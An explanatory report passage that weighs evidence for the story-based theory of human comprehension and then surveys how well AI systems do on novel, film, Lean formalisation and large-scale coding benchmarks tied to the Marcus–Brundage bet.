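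Other evidence suggests that humans are much better than apes at remembering order. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A Test of Memory for Stimulus Sequences in Great Apes*, tried to teach a few bonobos to recognise the order in which two coloured shapes appeared. The bonobos had not learned it after more than 2,000 attempts, while people learned it almost at once. Apes may have done so much better with the films because an attack, unlike a coloured shape, has meaning for them. But an animal that struggles to remember order would have trouble with a long plot.

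Apes also differ from humans in what they can express. Winston and Holmes cite the linguist Charles Yang's comparison of young children with Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned some American Sign Language. The children freely combined words in new ways, but Nim's signing gave no evidence that he could.

Winston's hypothesis involves the abilities to tell, understand and recombine stories. The films show that apes have at least a simple form of understanding. There is no good evidence that an ape has told another ape about an event the other missed, or combined two remembered events into an invented one. Telling and recombining stories separates people from apes, but so does language, and no known species has one without the other. Comparing species therefore can't show whether stories made human intelligence possible or whether language made both human intelligence and stories possible.

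### One passage, with and without a picture

The best-known evidence for the story view of comprehension comes from Bransford and Johnson's *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972). In the study, people heard a passage about popping balloons, closed windows, a broken wire and an instrument string that might break. Every sentence was ordinary English, but the passage as a whole made little sense.

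A picture made the passage intelligible. It showed a man with a guitar serenading a woman at a high window, with balloons holding up a loudspeaker so that she could hear him. Bransford and Johnson divided 50 people into five groups of ten. Each person rated how well they had understood the passage, from 1 to 7, and then wrote down as many of its 14 ideas as they could remember.

| Condition | Comprehension (out of 7) | Ideas recalled (out of 14) |
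|---|---|---|
| Heard the passage once, no picture | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Heard it twice, no picture | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Saw the picture afterwards | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Saw the same objects beforehand, wrongly arranged | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Saw the full picture beforehand | 6.1 | 8.0 |

The wrongly arranged picture served as a control. It showed the balloons, the loudspeaker and the man, so people who saw it knew which objects the passage was about, but they recalled hardly more than those who saw no picture. People had to know how the objects were connected. Seeing the correct picture afterwards did not help, so they also had to know this while they were listening.

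In a second experiment, Bransford and Johnson gave people a vague description of a procedure that involves sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. People who knew beforehand that it was about washing clothes recalled an average of 5.8 of the description's 18 ideas. Those who never learned the topic recalled 2.8, and those who learned it afterwards recalled 2.7.

These results are strong evidence that comprehension involves joining separate pieces of information, but weaker evidence that only a story can join them. In the first experiment, the pieces were joined by a picture of how some objects were arranged, and in the second by the name of a household chore. Winston and Holmes would count following a recipe as a kind of story understanding, so they could perhaps count doing laundry too. A single picture of a man and a loudspeaker is harder to count as a story, although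 a viewer may well imagine what led up to the scene.

### How a reader settles on a meaning

In *The Role of Knowledge in Discourse Comprehension* (1988), the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed a more detailed account of how readers connect pieces of text. His construction–integration model has two phases. During construction, a reader turns the words into simple statements and recalls associated ideas without checking whether they fit the context. During integration, ideas that fit together strengthen each other and the rest fade.

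Take the sentences "Anna sat on the bank. The water was cold." Construction produces four items:

- the statement that Anna sat on the bank;
- the statement that the water was cold;
- the idea that the bank is the side of a river;
- the idea that the bank is a place that keeps money.

Both meanings of "bank" are linked to the first statement. Only the riverside is linked to the water, and the two meanings conflict. To put numbers on this, give each link a strength of 1 and the conflict a strength of −1, and let each item also have a link of 1 to itself. All four items start with an activation of 1. In each round, an item's new activation is the sum of the current activations of the items it is linked to, each multiplied by the strength of the link:

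new aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ × aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation of item j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between items i and j. Negative results become zero, and then every activation is divided by the largest one so that the numbers don't keep growing.

In the first round, the riverside gets 1 each from itself, Anna and the water, and loses 1 to the money bank, for a total of 2. The money bank gets 1 each from itself and Anna, and loses 1 to the riverside, for a total of 1. The largest total is 3, for Anna's statement, and dividing by it gives 0.67 for the riverside and 0.33 for the money bank.

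| Round | Anna sat on the bank | The water was cold | Riverside | Money bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 |
| Settled | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

With the first sentence alone, both meanings would have settled at 0.5. The second sentence resolves the ambiguity although it doesn't mention a bank.

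Experiments on reading support the two phases. In *Time Course of Priming for Associate and Inference Words in a Discourse Context*, Till, Mross and Kintsch (1988) had people read that all the buildings in a town had collapsed except the mint. About a fifth of a second after reading "mint", people were quicker to recognise words related to either of its meanings, such as "money" and "candy". Soon afterwards, they were quicker only for "money". They took up to about a second to become quicker at recognising "earthquake", which they had to infer from the whole sentence.

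Kintsch's model partly supports the narrative view. It explains how separate pieces of information can form a coherent whole, but it doesn't require characters, a sequence of events or even causes, because the links can be associations of any kind. Kintsch also used the model to explain how children solve arithmetic word problems, where the connected whole is a set of quantities.

### Causes and memory for stories

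Causes are especially important when the text is a story. In *Causal Thinking and the Representation of Narrative Events*, Trabasso and van den Broek (1985) drew each story as a network. They counted one event as a cause of another if, in the circumstances of the story, the second would not have happened without the first.

The method can be applied to a very short story: "Ben spilled some milk. The floor was wet. His sister came in, humming. She slipped. She missed her train." Without the spill the floor would have been dry, and without the wet floor the sister would not have slipped. She also had to come in to slip, and slipping made her miss the train. The slip has three connections and the humming has none, so readers should remember the slip better.

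Trabasso and van den Broek found that people were more likely to recall events from a story, and to include them in summaries, if the events had more causal connections or were on the chain that runs from the start of the story to its outcome. People also judged these events more important.

This is good evidence that readers of stories keep track of causes. Drama may explain some of the effect, because writers tend to give dramatic events many causes and consequences, and people remember such events. The experiments used only stories, so they don't show whether people build the same kind of network when they read a map or a proof.

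### Do readers make that many inferences?

Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff thought that psychologists had exaggerated how much readers work out as they read. In *Inferences about Predictable Events* (1986), they gave people a sentence in which an actress suddenly falls from the fourteenth storey during filming. Most people would say, if asked, that she dies. If readers had already concluded this while reading, they should have had trouble saying whether the word "dead" had appeared in the text. The interference was too weak and inconsistent to support that explanation, and McKoon and Ratcliff concluded that readers store a vaguer idea, such as that something bad happened.

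*Inference during Reading* (1992) developed this into the minimalist hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, readers with no special purpose automatically make only the inferences they need to connect nearby sentences and those they can make from information that comes easily to mind. Readers can work out more, such as how an event fits a character's overall plan, but usually do so only when they have a reason to.

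Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), in *Updating a Mental Model*, found evidence that readers sometimes connect more than this. Early in one of their stories, readers learn that Mary is a strict vegetarian. Several sentences later she orders a cheeseburger. The order fits the sentences around it, so a reader who checked only those would notice nothing odd. But people read that line more slowly than they did when the story had not described Mary as a vegetarian.

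A minimalist can reply that the word "cheeseburger" reminds readers of the earlier description, without any effort on their part to follow the whole plot. That explains the result, but it also implies that readers are sensitive to contradictions across a whole story. The evidence fits a middle position, in which people build a partial account as they read and fill it in when something puzzles them or somebody asks a question. The strong narrative view, that readers always build a complete story, is probably false, but it is still plausible that they build enough of one to keep reading.

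### A coherent story can be false

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left half can speak. In *The Integrated Mind*, Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978) described what happened when they showed such a patient two pictures at once.

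The left half of a split-brain patient's brain saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. When he chose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow. The left half, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. When researchers asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

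His explanation is coherent and connects all the information available to the left half of his brain, but it doesn't explain his choice. People with intact brains do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

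These cases support the idea that people readily make up stories to explain what they observe. They are also a serious problem for the claim that comprehension consists in making a coherent story, because the patient had a coherent story and still misunderstood his own behaviour. A defender can reasonably add that the story must also be accurate, but then coherence is not enough, and understanding the world also requires checking a story against evidence.

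### Proofs, maps and machines

People also understand things that don't seem to be stories, such as a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Each odd number is a set of pairs with one left over, and the two left over make another pair. Someone who sees this understands why the result must hold for every pair of odd numbers. The facts in the proof are all true at once and none causes another, though a teacher may present them in order.

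A map has no built-in order either. Nautilus' *The Storytelling Computer* describes oral traditions that chart a region through a character's journey from one landmark to the next. But someone who understands a map can find a short cut between two places that the tale doesn't connect. *Spatial representation across species* treats language and maps as human inventions that extend a sense of space we share with other animals, and argues that the two represent information in quite different ways.

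A machine is a harder case for the story view. In a row of three gears, turning the first clockwise turns the second anticlockwise and the third clockwise. Anyone who can predict this understands the mechanism. The mechanism involves causes, so it could be told as a story. But the gears all turn together, and someone who understands them can also predict what would happen if you turned the third gear instead of the first.

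In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson rejects the common claim that everyone experiences their life as a story, or ought to. He says that he has no sense of his own life as a narrative, and that some other people don't either. He is writing about how people understand themselves, so he could be right even if every reader of a novel builds a story in their head. But he does show that a person can remember and understand past events without making them parts of one continuing story.

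Strawson also anticipates the common reply that even making coffee involves narrative, because you have to think ahead and do things in the right order. He answers that if this is all "narrative" means, the claim is trivial. The same answer applies to Winston's treatment of recipes as stories.

### Does a wider meaning of "story" help?

A defender of the narrative view could define "story" as any connected causal model. This definition covers the gears and the laundry and fits the findings on memory for stories, but it excludes the proof and the map, whose parts are not connected by causes. To include those, the defender would have to define "story" as any set of connected descriptions.

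| Meaning of "story" | Laundry | Gears | Map | Proof | Do apes have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters who pursue goals over time | No | No | No | No | They can follow simple cases, but there is no good evidence that they tell stories |
| Events connected by cause | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, in simple forms |
| Any connected descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the descriptions need not be symbolic |

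Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people think by using a small-scale model of reality in their heads. If a story, in the widest meaning of the word, is simply such a model, the narrative view mostly renames his proposal.

A wider meaning of "story" also makes it more likely that apes have stories, which weakens the Strong Story Hypothesis. Winston and Holmes partly avoid this problem by requiring a symbolic inner language. But that requirement would then have to explain most of the difference between humans and apes, and the blue wall experiments no longer give it much support.

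### What survives

The Strong Story Hypothesis is most defensible as a claim about telling and recombining stories. Other primates can follow a short series of events, but there is no good evidence that they describe events to others who weren't there or invent new events from old ones, as people routinely do. Whether stories are the source of human intelligence is still open, since a better memory for order, or language itself, could have come first. A useful experiment would be to show apes the same scenes in two orders, only one of which gives a character a reason to act, and test whether the apes expect different things.

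The evidence supports the story view for accounts of people acting over time. Readers of these accounts build a partial network of causes and motives, and what they understand and remember depends heavily on it. For comprehension in general, the evidence supports the broader claim that people build a connected model and need to check it against the facts. A reader who can explain why Macduff kills Macbeth has shown that she can build one kind of model, but she might still be unable to follow a proof or read a map.

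## How well do AI systems now understand novels and films?

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa. It mostly dodged their questions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject. Marcus responded in The New Yorker with the comprehension challenge, to build a program that could watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Marcus recalls the episode, includes one of his sample questions, about the crime drama *Breaking Bad*: why did Walter White consider having Jessie killed? A program that hadn't followed the plot could not answer correctly by joking.

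Two AI researchers, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, helped Marcus try to turn the idea into a contest. In January 2015 they gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, and the group favoured a competition with several events. One event used Winograd schemas, the ambiguous-pronoun sentences that Metaculus later used in its AGI question. Four systems attempted 60 of them in 2016, and the best got 58% right. Marcus hoped to add the comprehension challenge as another event, but that required many questions about each story or video and a fair way to mark the answers.

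### Why the questions are hard to write

A question is a poor test of comprehension if a program can answer it by finding matching words. For example, *MeReader* (2026), which tests reading assistants for e-books, includes a question about the three slogans of the Party in *1984*. Orwell prints the slogans in the novel, so a program can answer by copying them. To explain why Winston trusts O'Brien, the program would have to connect several scenes.

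The novel or film also has to be new to the system. Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, imagine a spy thriller so recent that nobody has posted study notes for it online. A good system should be able to say who leaked the secrets, what the enemy planned to do with them, why the protagonist flew to Moscow and how the story makes a reader feel.

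People can reasonably give different answers to that last question, which makes it hard to mark. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options contain hints, and choosing an answer is easier than producing one.

Paritosh and Marcus proposed a game that would generate questions and answers about a story. A reader and a judge have the story, but a guesser does not. In each round, either the reader or the guesser asks a question, both answer it independently, and the judge tries to identify the reader's answer. Both answers then go on a shared board, so the guesser gradually learns the story. Once the judge can no longer tell the two players apart, the board should contain roughly what a person would learn from reading the story.

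A weakness of the game as a test for machines is that readers have no reason to ask about the obvious, since they earn nothing for a question that the guesser can answer from general knowledge. A machine might not know that a character who has left the house can't hear a conversation in the kitchen, but hardly any reader would think to ask about that.

### Deciding first what a reader should know

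In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint about most reading tests. They compare the way researchers kept adding questions that looked difficult to a sprinter training by copying whatever exercises look hard in the gym. They propose first listing what any reader of a story should know: where things are, when events happen, what causes them and what motivates the characters. Psychologists have found that people track these things when they read.

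Their example is a story fragment in which Rover runs out of the door when Allie arrives, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in.

| Kind of knowledge | What a reader should know |
|---|---|
| Where | Rover is in the yard until he runs back in, and in the house after that |
| When | Allie arrives just before Rover runs out, and it is still raining at the end |
| Cause | Rover gets rained on because he is outside |
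| Motive | Rover runs in because he would rather not get rained on |

Rover's motive takes the most explaining. Dunietz and colleagues treat "Why did Rover run inside?" as asking why he ran inside rather than staying where he was. Running inside will put him indoors. Rain falls on things outdoors but not indoors, so he will stop getting rained on, which most dogs prefer. The fragment doesn't state any of these steps, or even that Rover is a dog, but a reader who didn't know them couldn't explain what he did.

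To turn this into a test, several people write such a record for each story, and an organiser merges the records into a marking scheme. Facts that more people mention count for more. Five people tried this on 12 stories. They largely agreed about causes and motives, but split their explanations into different steps.

Dunietz and colleagues also tested XLNet, a language model of the time, on two short stories, asking about each fact in at least two ways. XLNet answered 37% of the questions correctly, but got every version right for only 20% of the facts. Two people averaged 96% and 93%. XLNet's low score is now out of date, but the method is still useful because somebody who knows why Rover came in can answer however the question is worded. *CogME* (2021) extends the approach to stories told in video.

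Dunietz and colleagues call their list a minimum. It leaves out a story's message and humour, so a machine could know everything on the list without understanding either.

The comic-book test suggested by a reader of Marcus's letter includes jokes and is much shorter. A comic is a good choice because understanding it requires combining words with pictures and working out what happened between panels. With only a few pages to read, a machine's mistakes would be unlikely to result from the length of the text. But the test would not show whether the machine could remember on page 300 a promise that somebody made on page 10. It also could not replace the kitchen test, as the reader intended it to.

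### Tests on whole novels

Researchers have tested programs on whole books for years. NarrativeQA, from 2018, has 46,675 questions about 1,572 stories, according to *CLIPPER* (2025). *NovelHopQA* (2025) uses 83 novels that are out of copyright, and its questions require a model to connect up to four paragraphs. Old novels are convenient because anyone may copy them, but models have probably been trained on them and on essays about them.

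Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) mostly avoided this problem in *One Thousand and One Pairs* by asking people who had recently read new novels to write pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. Their benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. A model is given the whole book and one claim at a time, and a pair counts as correct only if the model labels both claims correctly. A model that labels every claim true therefore scores zero, while guessing at random scores 25% on average.

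NoCha's website gives an example pair of claims about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. One claim is that a character called Nusis can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the other is that she can't. The second is true because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning. Someone who only looked for sentences about keys and portals could easily get this wrong.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, got 55.8% of the pairs right. Human readers scored 97.4%, but that figure is for single claims. GPT-4o labelled about 77% of single claims correctly, so it trailed the readers by about 20 points, about half the gap between 55.8% and 97.4%.

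Models have improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *PRELUDE* that language models have "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. Karpinska and colleagues built that part from classic novels and kept the new books private, both for copyright reasons and to stop companies from training on the questions. Success on the public part is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a book it has never seen.

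Yu and colleagues tried a different way to prevent recall. They had language models invent short backstories for characters in 13 novels, and people who had read the novels several times judged whether each of the 795 backstories fitted. In one, Eustace Scrubb of the Narnia books was born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. In another, Abbé Faria of *The Count of Monte Cristo* studied an Indian medical text in his youth. No single sentence rules this out, but Faria never shows medical knowledge in the novel and speaks no Hindi. Judging 88% of the backstories required evidence from more than one part of the book.

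On a sample of these cases, people scored 81.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1. Gemini was given five worked examples but not the book, so it had to rely on what it remembered. When Yu and colleagues gave it 40 passages found by a search, its score fell to 60.7. The result therefore compares a model's memory of a novel with the knowledge of people who had studied it, and doesn't show how well Gemini would have done after reading the whole text.

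*SagaScale* (2026) provides that kind of comparison for full-length novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.4% of questions correctly without the book and between 50.1% and 79.6% with it, depending on which of three methods supplied the text. Most of its success therefore came from access to the book.

The newest results on long fiction suggest that finding the right passage is now the main difficulty. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly when it was given the correct chapter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. When an ordinary search chose the passages, both scored about 18%. With a search that used a graph of the story, Opus scored 90% and Gemini 84%. Gemini's near-perfect score is the better evidence because Opus had helped to check the benchmark. However, questions that can be answered from one chapter are easier than questions about how a character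 changes over an entire book.

### Tests on films

Following a film means combining pictures, speech, music and editing over about two hours. *CineSubBench* (2026) simplifies the task by giving models only the subtitles of 1,012 films. This makes it possible to test systems that can't process video, but leaves out anything the characters do without speaking.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. They chose 61 films, none later than 1963, that had been popular in their day and were probably out of copyright. Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. One question is why a murderer stayed at the scene of his crime. Another is whether the audience or a character is the first to see somebody enter a room.

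Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, did best. Its score depended heavily on what it received.

| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 26.6% |
| 256 still pictures from the film | 39.3% |
| A transcript of the dialogue | 48.1% |
| Written descriptions of clips about a minute long, made from picture and sound | 58.9% |
| The whole film with sound | 61.1% |

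If an AI system is given 256 pictures from a 90-minute film, they are 21 seconds apart, so it can miss a glance or the theft of a letter. The dialogue helped more than the pictures, but neither was enough alone.

Members of the research team answered 82.0% of the questions correctly. They were tested only on questions they had not written, and they could go back to the film to check. Guessing alone would give 25%. If the team members and the model guessed whenever they didn't know, the team members knew the answers to 76% of the questions and the model knew about 48%, a wider gap than their scores show.

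However, the comparison is not entirely fair to the model. People were scored on 133 questions about ten films, apparently before Bamman and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from memory. The remaining questions may be harder for people too.

People score well below 100% on such tests. In *CineMME* (2026), six graduate volunteers correctly answered 78% of questions about film clips. They got 89% on questions about what they could see or hear, but only 67% on questions about how a scene was presented. Bamman and colleagues attribute some of the human errors on their test to ambiguous options and easily missed details. A machine that scored 80% on tests like these would do about as well as an attentive person.

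### Plot holes, motives, spoilers and jokes

To spot a plot hole, a reader has to compare each event with everything that came before it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests this with stories, half of which contain a continuity error. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, judged 71% of the stories correctly at low reasoning effort, compared with 50% for guessing. When it reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but it detected only 44% of the errors and correctly located the error in about a third of the flawed stories. A small Llama model, also old now, did no better than chance because it reported an error in almost every story.

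According to Epoch AI, Fiction.liveBench mainly tests whether models understand what characters believe and what the author leaves unstated. It has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for creative writers. Each story comes in several lengths that keep the same key details. This design is useful because a model that answers correctly about the short version but not the long one can evidently make the inference and has probably missed a detail in the longer text.

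The film task in the Marcus–Brundage bet also requires a summary without spoilers. *MeReader* includes 300 trials in which small offline models had to avoid revealing later events to someone partway through a classic novel. Summarising a film is harder in one respect, because the system has to work out which events are surprises and describe the story without them, whereas a reading assistant can ignore everything after the current page.

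The same task requires the system to know when to laugh, and there is least evidence about this ability. None of the eight question categories that Bamman and colleagues used is about humour, so a model could get full marks without recognising a joke.

### What the mistakes show

Models lose details in long texts. In the NoCha results, the leading models of 2024 got 59.8% of pairs of claims right when one or two sentences of the book were enough to judge them, but 41.6% when the whole book was relevant. Extra text also lowered accuracy. Karpinska and colleagues gave models the same claims about a short story, with either the story alone or the entire collection it came from. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the collection.

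GPT-4o did surprisingly little better with a whole novel than with excerpts from it. On the same set of claims, it scored 58% with the full text and 51% with the 50 excerpts that best matched each claim, which on average made up about a sixth of the book.

Models also invented events. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about whom a woman in one thriller called for help with a dead body, but it supported its answer with a made-up quotation in which a man puts his hands around her neck.

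That answer would have counted as correct in a test that recorded only "true" or "false". Karpinska and colleagues checked the explanations that models gave for their correct labels, and found mistakes in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini Flash 1.5's. Yu and colleagues found the same problem a year later. The best system trailed people by more than 15% when only its answers were scored, and by more than 30% when its reasoning also had to be right.

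Some errors suggest that the model had no consistent picture of the story. In one case, it denied that a certain key came from a character's wooden chest when judging one claim, but accepted this when judging the matching false claim. It read the book afresh for each claim, so the contradiction came from two separate readings of the same text rather than from revising an earlier answer.

People also build only a partial account of a novel, but those Dunietz and colleagues tested gave much more consistent answers than XLNet. Newer models probably give fewer contradictory answers than those of 2024, and a panel could easily check this by asking each question several times.

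### Reading or remembering?

Marcus and Brundage rule out reading reviews, but a model may have learned from reviews of an older film during training. Bamman and colleagues tested for this by asking three leading models questions about films, giving them only each film's title and year. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered 39% to 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They did well on topics that critics often discuss, such as symbolism, and worse on what is visible in a particular shot.

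Bamman and colleagues then removed 151 questions, which lowered the three models' average score without the film to about 25%. On the remaining 628, Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.6% without the film and 61.1% with it, so most of its success must have come from the film. Gemini did no better on films that appear more often on the web. Memory may still have helped somewhat, because Gemini's scores with the film tended to be higher for films on which it also guessed better without it.

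Changing the names in an old novel does not reliably stop a model from recognising it. Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from novels that another research team had altered in this way, and the model recognised the originals and identified the changes. Using books published after the model's training ended is a better safeguard.

A new book can still have a familiar plot. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may guess that the helpful colleague is the traitor. The NoCha results weakly suggest this, since models did best on historical fiction (56.4%) and worst on stories set in invented or altered worlds (38.8%), where general knowledge helps least. But the invented-world books were longer on average, and their claims may have been harder.

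Researchers could test directly whether a system follows a story or guesses from familiar plots by preparing two versions of a new novel that differ in one early scene. Only one version would give a character a good reason for revenge. A system that follows the text should explain a murder later in the book differently for each version, while one that relies on familiar plots would probably give the same explanation for both.

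These experiments show that current systems use the text or film in front of them. They are weaker evidence that a system builds one connected account of the whole work, as the narrative view of comprehension requires. *Narrative World Model* comes closest to testing this, since a graph of the story raised scores from 18% to between 84% and 90%. The graph resembles the network of events that Winston's Genesis program built. But the researchers supplied the graph to help the models find passages, so the improvement doesn't show that the models build anything like it themselves.

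### Are the film and novel tasks met?

The novel-reading task is probably within reach, but published results don't yet show a system passing it. Mid-2026 models can answer almost any question about a chapter when given the right one. The books in NoCha average about 98,500 words, which the larger models can easily read at once. A panel would still need to see a current model read new novels from beginning to end and answer questions reliably, because the scores on new whole novels date from 2024 and the better scores since then are for classics or selected chapters.

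AI systems are further from completing the film task. The best result on whole films is 61%, compared with 82% for people, and the task also includes jokes and a summary without spoilers. This is less discouraging for Brundage than it looks, because Bamman and colleagues did not run the strongest models on the films themselves, and the bet is about new mainstream films, on which a model could do better or worse than on films from before 1964.

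The bet's allowance for computing and labour would also pay for software that breaks a film into scenes and keeps notes, but this may help less than one would expect. Gemini 3 Flash did no better with written descriptions of each clip than with the whole film, and did much worse when a program searched those descriptions for relevant ones.

### What a decisive trial would require

The judges could settle the film task by testing a system without internet access on films that have just opened, provided its training ended before anyone had written about them. Ordinary viewers would see the same films under the same rules, because being able to rewind is an advantage. The judges would also need to agree on the harness beforehand, because in the tests on novels the same model can score very differently depending on how it receives the text.

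Both the viewers and the system would then answer questions in their own words. The questions should cover places, times, causes and motives, as Dunietz and colleagues propose, and each should be worded in more than one way. Examiners would mark both the answers and the explanations without knowing who wrote them, and would count invented events separately. A second copy of the system should get only the title and trailer, and a third only the dialogue. If either did nearly as well as the copy that saw the film, the questions would be too easy.

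With 20 films and 15 questions about each, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, or more if some films are much harder than others. A test of this size would be practical, since running Gemini 3 Flash on all 61 films took Bamman and colleagues about 37 hours. The same procedure would work for novels, although the human volunteers would need several weeks to read 20 of them.

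"Reliably" would then need a numerical pass mark. Attentive people get about 80% on the existing film tests, so it might be fair to require the system to match the median viewer's score and invent no more events than that viewer does. To test whether the system understands the jokes, the judges could record when a cinema audience laughs and compare those moments with the ones the system marks as funny. Individual viewers should also mark the funny moments, because people laugh at different things and the system should only have to agree with the audience as often as those viewers do.

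## Which of the other tasks in the bets can AI systems now do?

The judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet don't have to rule until after the end of 2027. There appears to be no early ruling and no 2026 score from either man, so the verdicts below are this report's own, based on the published terms. On a strict reading, a task is met only if a trial has satisfied every word of it. On a lenient reading, the judges may infer from related work that a well-funded attempt would succeed. Marcus and Brundage lean towards the lenient reading, since they ask whether each task is technically feasible.

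At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* said AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the ten tasks. Marcus had said that he "wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved" by then. Much has changed since, especially in mathematics.

### Turning published proofs into code

Whether AI systems can now do the mathematics task depends on the phrase "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature". Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Mathlib is the library of mathematics that Lean's users have built together.

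In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, over five times the size of Mathlib. People gave only occasional high-level guidance.

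Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been formalising a more modern proof himself, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the model worked from a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The model also formalised a good deal of background theory. The amendment that followed Daniel Litt's objections exempts a machine from formalising papers that rest on a lot of unformalised work, but a system like this one may not need that exemption.

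Even so, this was one theorem. Anthropic chose it, mathematicians have been explaining it for thirty years, and Anthropic made several attempts before succeeding. The bet requires 20 successes out of 20, on papers from different areas.

Other projects come closer to that. *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The system did not formalise the proofs of earlier results that the papers relied on, and five of its seven proofs needed axioms beyond Lean's own. *Paper2Lean* (2026) tries to formalise 20 whole papers, the same number as in the bet, but all 20 are about mathematical optimisation.

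The best evidence of breadth is Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems. By late November 2026, a system called Axiom Prover had solved 264 of them, in fields as different as number theory, topology and the study of chaotic systems. However, the organisers supply each theorem already written in Lean, so the system doesn't have to translate it from English, and its proof doesn't have to follow the published argument.

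A mistake in translating the theorem can go unnoticed. Suppose a paper proves something about every number above 10, and a slip in the translation makes it "every number above 10 and below 5". No such number exists, so the statement is automatically true and the kernel accepts a proof of it. The code is correct but doesn't prove the paper's theorem. *Beyond the Library* guards against this by having AI agents translate the Lean back into English and compare it with the original. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) asks the paper's author instead, because "only the author knows what a statement is meant to say".

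That kind of help would not necessarily break the rules. The tasks about books, screenplays and discoveries must be done with "little or no human involvement", but the mathematics task has no such requirement. The bet's allowance, spread over 20 papers, is about $50,000 of computing and two and a half working days of a person's time per paper.

Some published proofs are also wrong. *Beyond the Library* found a gap in one of the STOC papers, and Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recalls that Andrew Wiles's first version of the proof, from 1993, contained an error. If one paper in 20 had a gap, a random sample of 20 would be free of gaps only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The judges should decide beforehand whether a machine passes by finding the gap or must also repair it.

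OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 includes many Lean proofs of results that OpenAI's own model had found. These proofs are weaker evidence for this task because the model did not have to be faithful to somebody else's text.

The mathematics task is the closest to being met. Different systems have shown that they can do each part of it, which are working from a published text, handling whole papers and covering many fields. Nobody has yet published a trial that combines these parts with a score of 20 out of 20, so a strict judge would still rule that the task hasn't been met. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave the looser 2022 version, which has a pass mark of 75%, an 83% chance of being met.

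### Ten thousand lines of code

The system must "reliably" produce "bug-free" code from an ordinary description or from a conversation with a "non-expert user".

The length of a program no longer stops AI systems from writing it. In July 2026, an AI system translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust, a job of 535,496 lines that took 11 days. But an engineer supervised the work, and the existing program already defined what the new one had to do. A shop owner who asks for software to track her stock doesn't provide such an exact specification.

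How well AI systems do a task depends heavily on whether the result can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at software jobs that take people years or even decades, provided that a computer can easily check the work and the job needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, it forecasts a job length of only hours or days.

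To compare this with the bet, suppose a programmer finishes 100 lines per working day, so 10,000 lines take 100 days. Redwood's forecast implies that a system would get a program of that length right more than half the time but less than 90% of the time, if the program is easy to check.

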